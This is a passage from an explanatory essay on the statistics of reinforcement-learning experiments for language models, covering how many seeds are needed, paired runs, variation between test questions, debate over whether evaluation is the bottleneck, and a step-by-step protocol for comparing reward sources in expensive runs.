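runs per combination, and twice as many for an interaction of the same size. With $\sigma=1$, a 1-point difference takes about 16 runs per combination. A 1-point interaction takes about 32, or 128 runs for a two-by-two experiment. Halving the effect quadruples these numbers.

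With three runs each, the chance of detecting a real 1-point difference is about 23%, even if $\sigma$ is known exactly. The measured difference would have to exceed 1.6 points to count as significant, so every detection would overstate the effect by at least 60%. If researchers publish mainly significant results, small experiments will exaggerate the differences between rewards.

The true spread may also be larger than 1 point. In *Where and What to Reward?*, two runs of one set-up with different seeds differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The 4.0-point gap implies a $\sigma$ of about 2.8, though an estimate from two runs is very rough. With that $\sigma$, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 125 runs per reward. The reward-model runs' advantage on open-ended tests was large enough to be clear with both seeds.

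### Rare failures and paired runs

The formulas work best when scores roughly follow a bell curve. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that the calculated error rates can be wrong when the usual assumptions don't hold. Patterson and colleagues give an example with DQN, an older algorithm, on a simple task where about 5% of runs failed badly. About 60% of ten-run samples would contain no failures, making the average look too high and the spread too small. Estimating the average accurately took about 30 runs.

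In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that comparisons of median scores needed 50–100 runs. The choice of which score to report could also reverse a ranking. The algorithm CURL had appeared better than a rival, DER, largely because its reported score was a maximum instead of the score at the end of training.

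Few groups can do 50 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals, plotting the distribution of all the scores, and summarising them by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean and needs fewer runs than the median. But Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide serious failures. If one reward makes a fifth of training runs collapse, the interquartile mean could leave out those runs.

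Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. Patterson and colleagues suggest giving both systems the same random conditions and analysing the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 16 runs per reward fall to 8. For language models, a pair could share the order of prompts and the critic's starting weights. But the two models' outputs soon diverge, so the correlation may be small, and researchers would have to measure it.

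Which parts of an experiment need repeating depends on the claim. Three PPO runs with one reward model show how reliably that reward model works. To support the claim that human preferences make a better reward than AI judgements, researchers also need to train new reward models, because any one of them may be unusually good or bad. Ideally, they would also use fresh samples of annotators' choices.

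### Variation between test questions

More training runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. If both policies answer the same $m$ questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\omega^2}{m}}$$

where $\omega$ measures how much the difference in success rate varies from question to question. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 point, $\omega$ is 20 points and the test has 500 questions. The standard error is 1.21 with three runs per reward and 0.96 with 16, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.89. With 30 questions, that limit would be 3.7. The second term matters if the claim is about problems of a certain kind, and drops out if it is only about the questions in the test. *What Broke & Why* mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

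Two rewards could produce the same average score while one improves results on easy problems and the other on hard ones, so it can also be worth comparing results by question. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, sorted the 30 AIME 2025 questions by how often a model solved them before reinforcement learning. The average rose during training mainly because the model became more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve. Most of the questions it had failed in all 32 initial attempts remained unsolved.

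Many published error bars cover only variation from the choice of questions or the sampling of answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ran existing models three times and noted that the resulting spread does not measure training variance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured that variance by repeating the training with only the seed changed, and found it was roughly twice as large as the error usually quoted.

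### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

Even a well-measured gap on a benchmark may not help a developer choose an algorithm for a different problem. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that this is why researchers still use variants of PPO after a decade. In this view, anyone who publishes a paper about an algorithm implicitly promises that its results will carry over to other problems readers care about. Benchmark scores are only weak evidence of that, so readers take the idea and ignore the results. PPO remains in use because people have seen it work in games, robotics and language models. New methods such as GRPO enter common use when they accompany a breakthrough, whether or not they are better in general.

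Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of tasks and agreeing on a rule for ranking them. Faster simulators would let more researchers do this. Vinitsky concedes that even 50 seeds can be too few, that the tasks might still not resemble the problems people care about, and that fast simulators favour algorithms that spend most of their time running the environment. Paxton (2026) provides some support from robotics, reporting that the researcher Jason Ma also called evaluation the bottleneck.

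The diagnosis is plausible, but Vinitsky offers no direct evidence that better algorithms are being overlooked. We would also expect PPO to stay in use this long if its rivals were only slightly better, or better only in some conditions. The rapid move to GRPO shows that developers are willing to switch, although it also supports the point that a prominent success persuades people more than benchmark tables do.

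There is also a case against the proposed ranking. Patterson and colleagues argue that showing one algorithm is better in general is nearly always infeasible, because nobody has defined the full range of problems. They expect explanations of why algorithms behave differently to generalize better than rankings. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO and explained how they differ instead of naming an overall winner, and developers can check how that explanation applies to their own batch size and critic settings. A single ranking would average over these conditions and over any interaction between algorithm and reward.

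Large-scale benchmarking also helps little with the language-model runs that use the most compute, because faster simulators do not reduce the compute needed to generate long outputs from a large model.

### A protocol for expensive runs

When developers can afford only one or two large runs, most of the evidence has to come from smaller ones. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Before training, write down the two rewards, the algorithm, the compute budget, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the smallest difference that would matter. State whether the claim concerns one particular reward model or a whole source of feedback.
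2. Choose a main yardstick that supplied neither reward, and a second one likely to make different errors. Read a sample of outputs from both policies, without knowing which is which, to check the judge or the extraction code.
3. Train all four combinations of reward and algorithm on a small model, with at least four seeds each. Pool the spread across the combinations to estimate $\sigma$, since three runs of a single combination could underestimate it by a factor of six. Then calculate how many runs the smallest important difference requires.
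4. Give each combination the same tuning budget, and add a control with random rewards. If equal tuning costs too much, Patterson and colleagues' advice is to put the favoured method at a disadvantage. If it still wins, the measured gap is probably an underestimate.
5. At full scale, change only the reward. If there is money for one more run, repeat one of the two systems with a new seed to check whether the small model's $\sigma$ is realistic. Without any repeats, treat a gap smaller than about $2.8\sigma$ as unresolved, because that is two standard errors for a difference between single runs.
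6. Publish every run, including those that collapsed, with the proxy reward and the yardstick score throughout training. If the large-scale experiment used only one algorithm, describe the result as the effect of the reward under that algorithm, and report the small-scale interaction separately.
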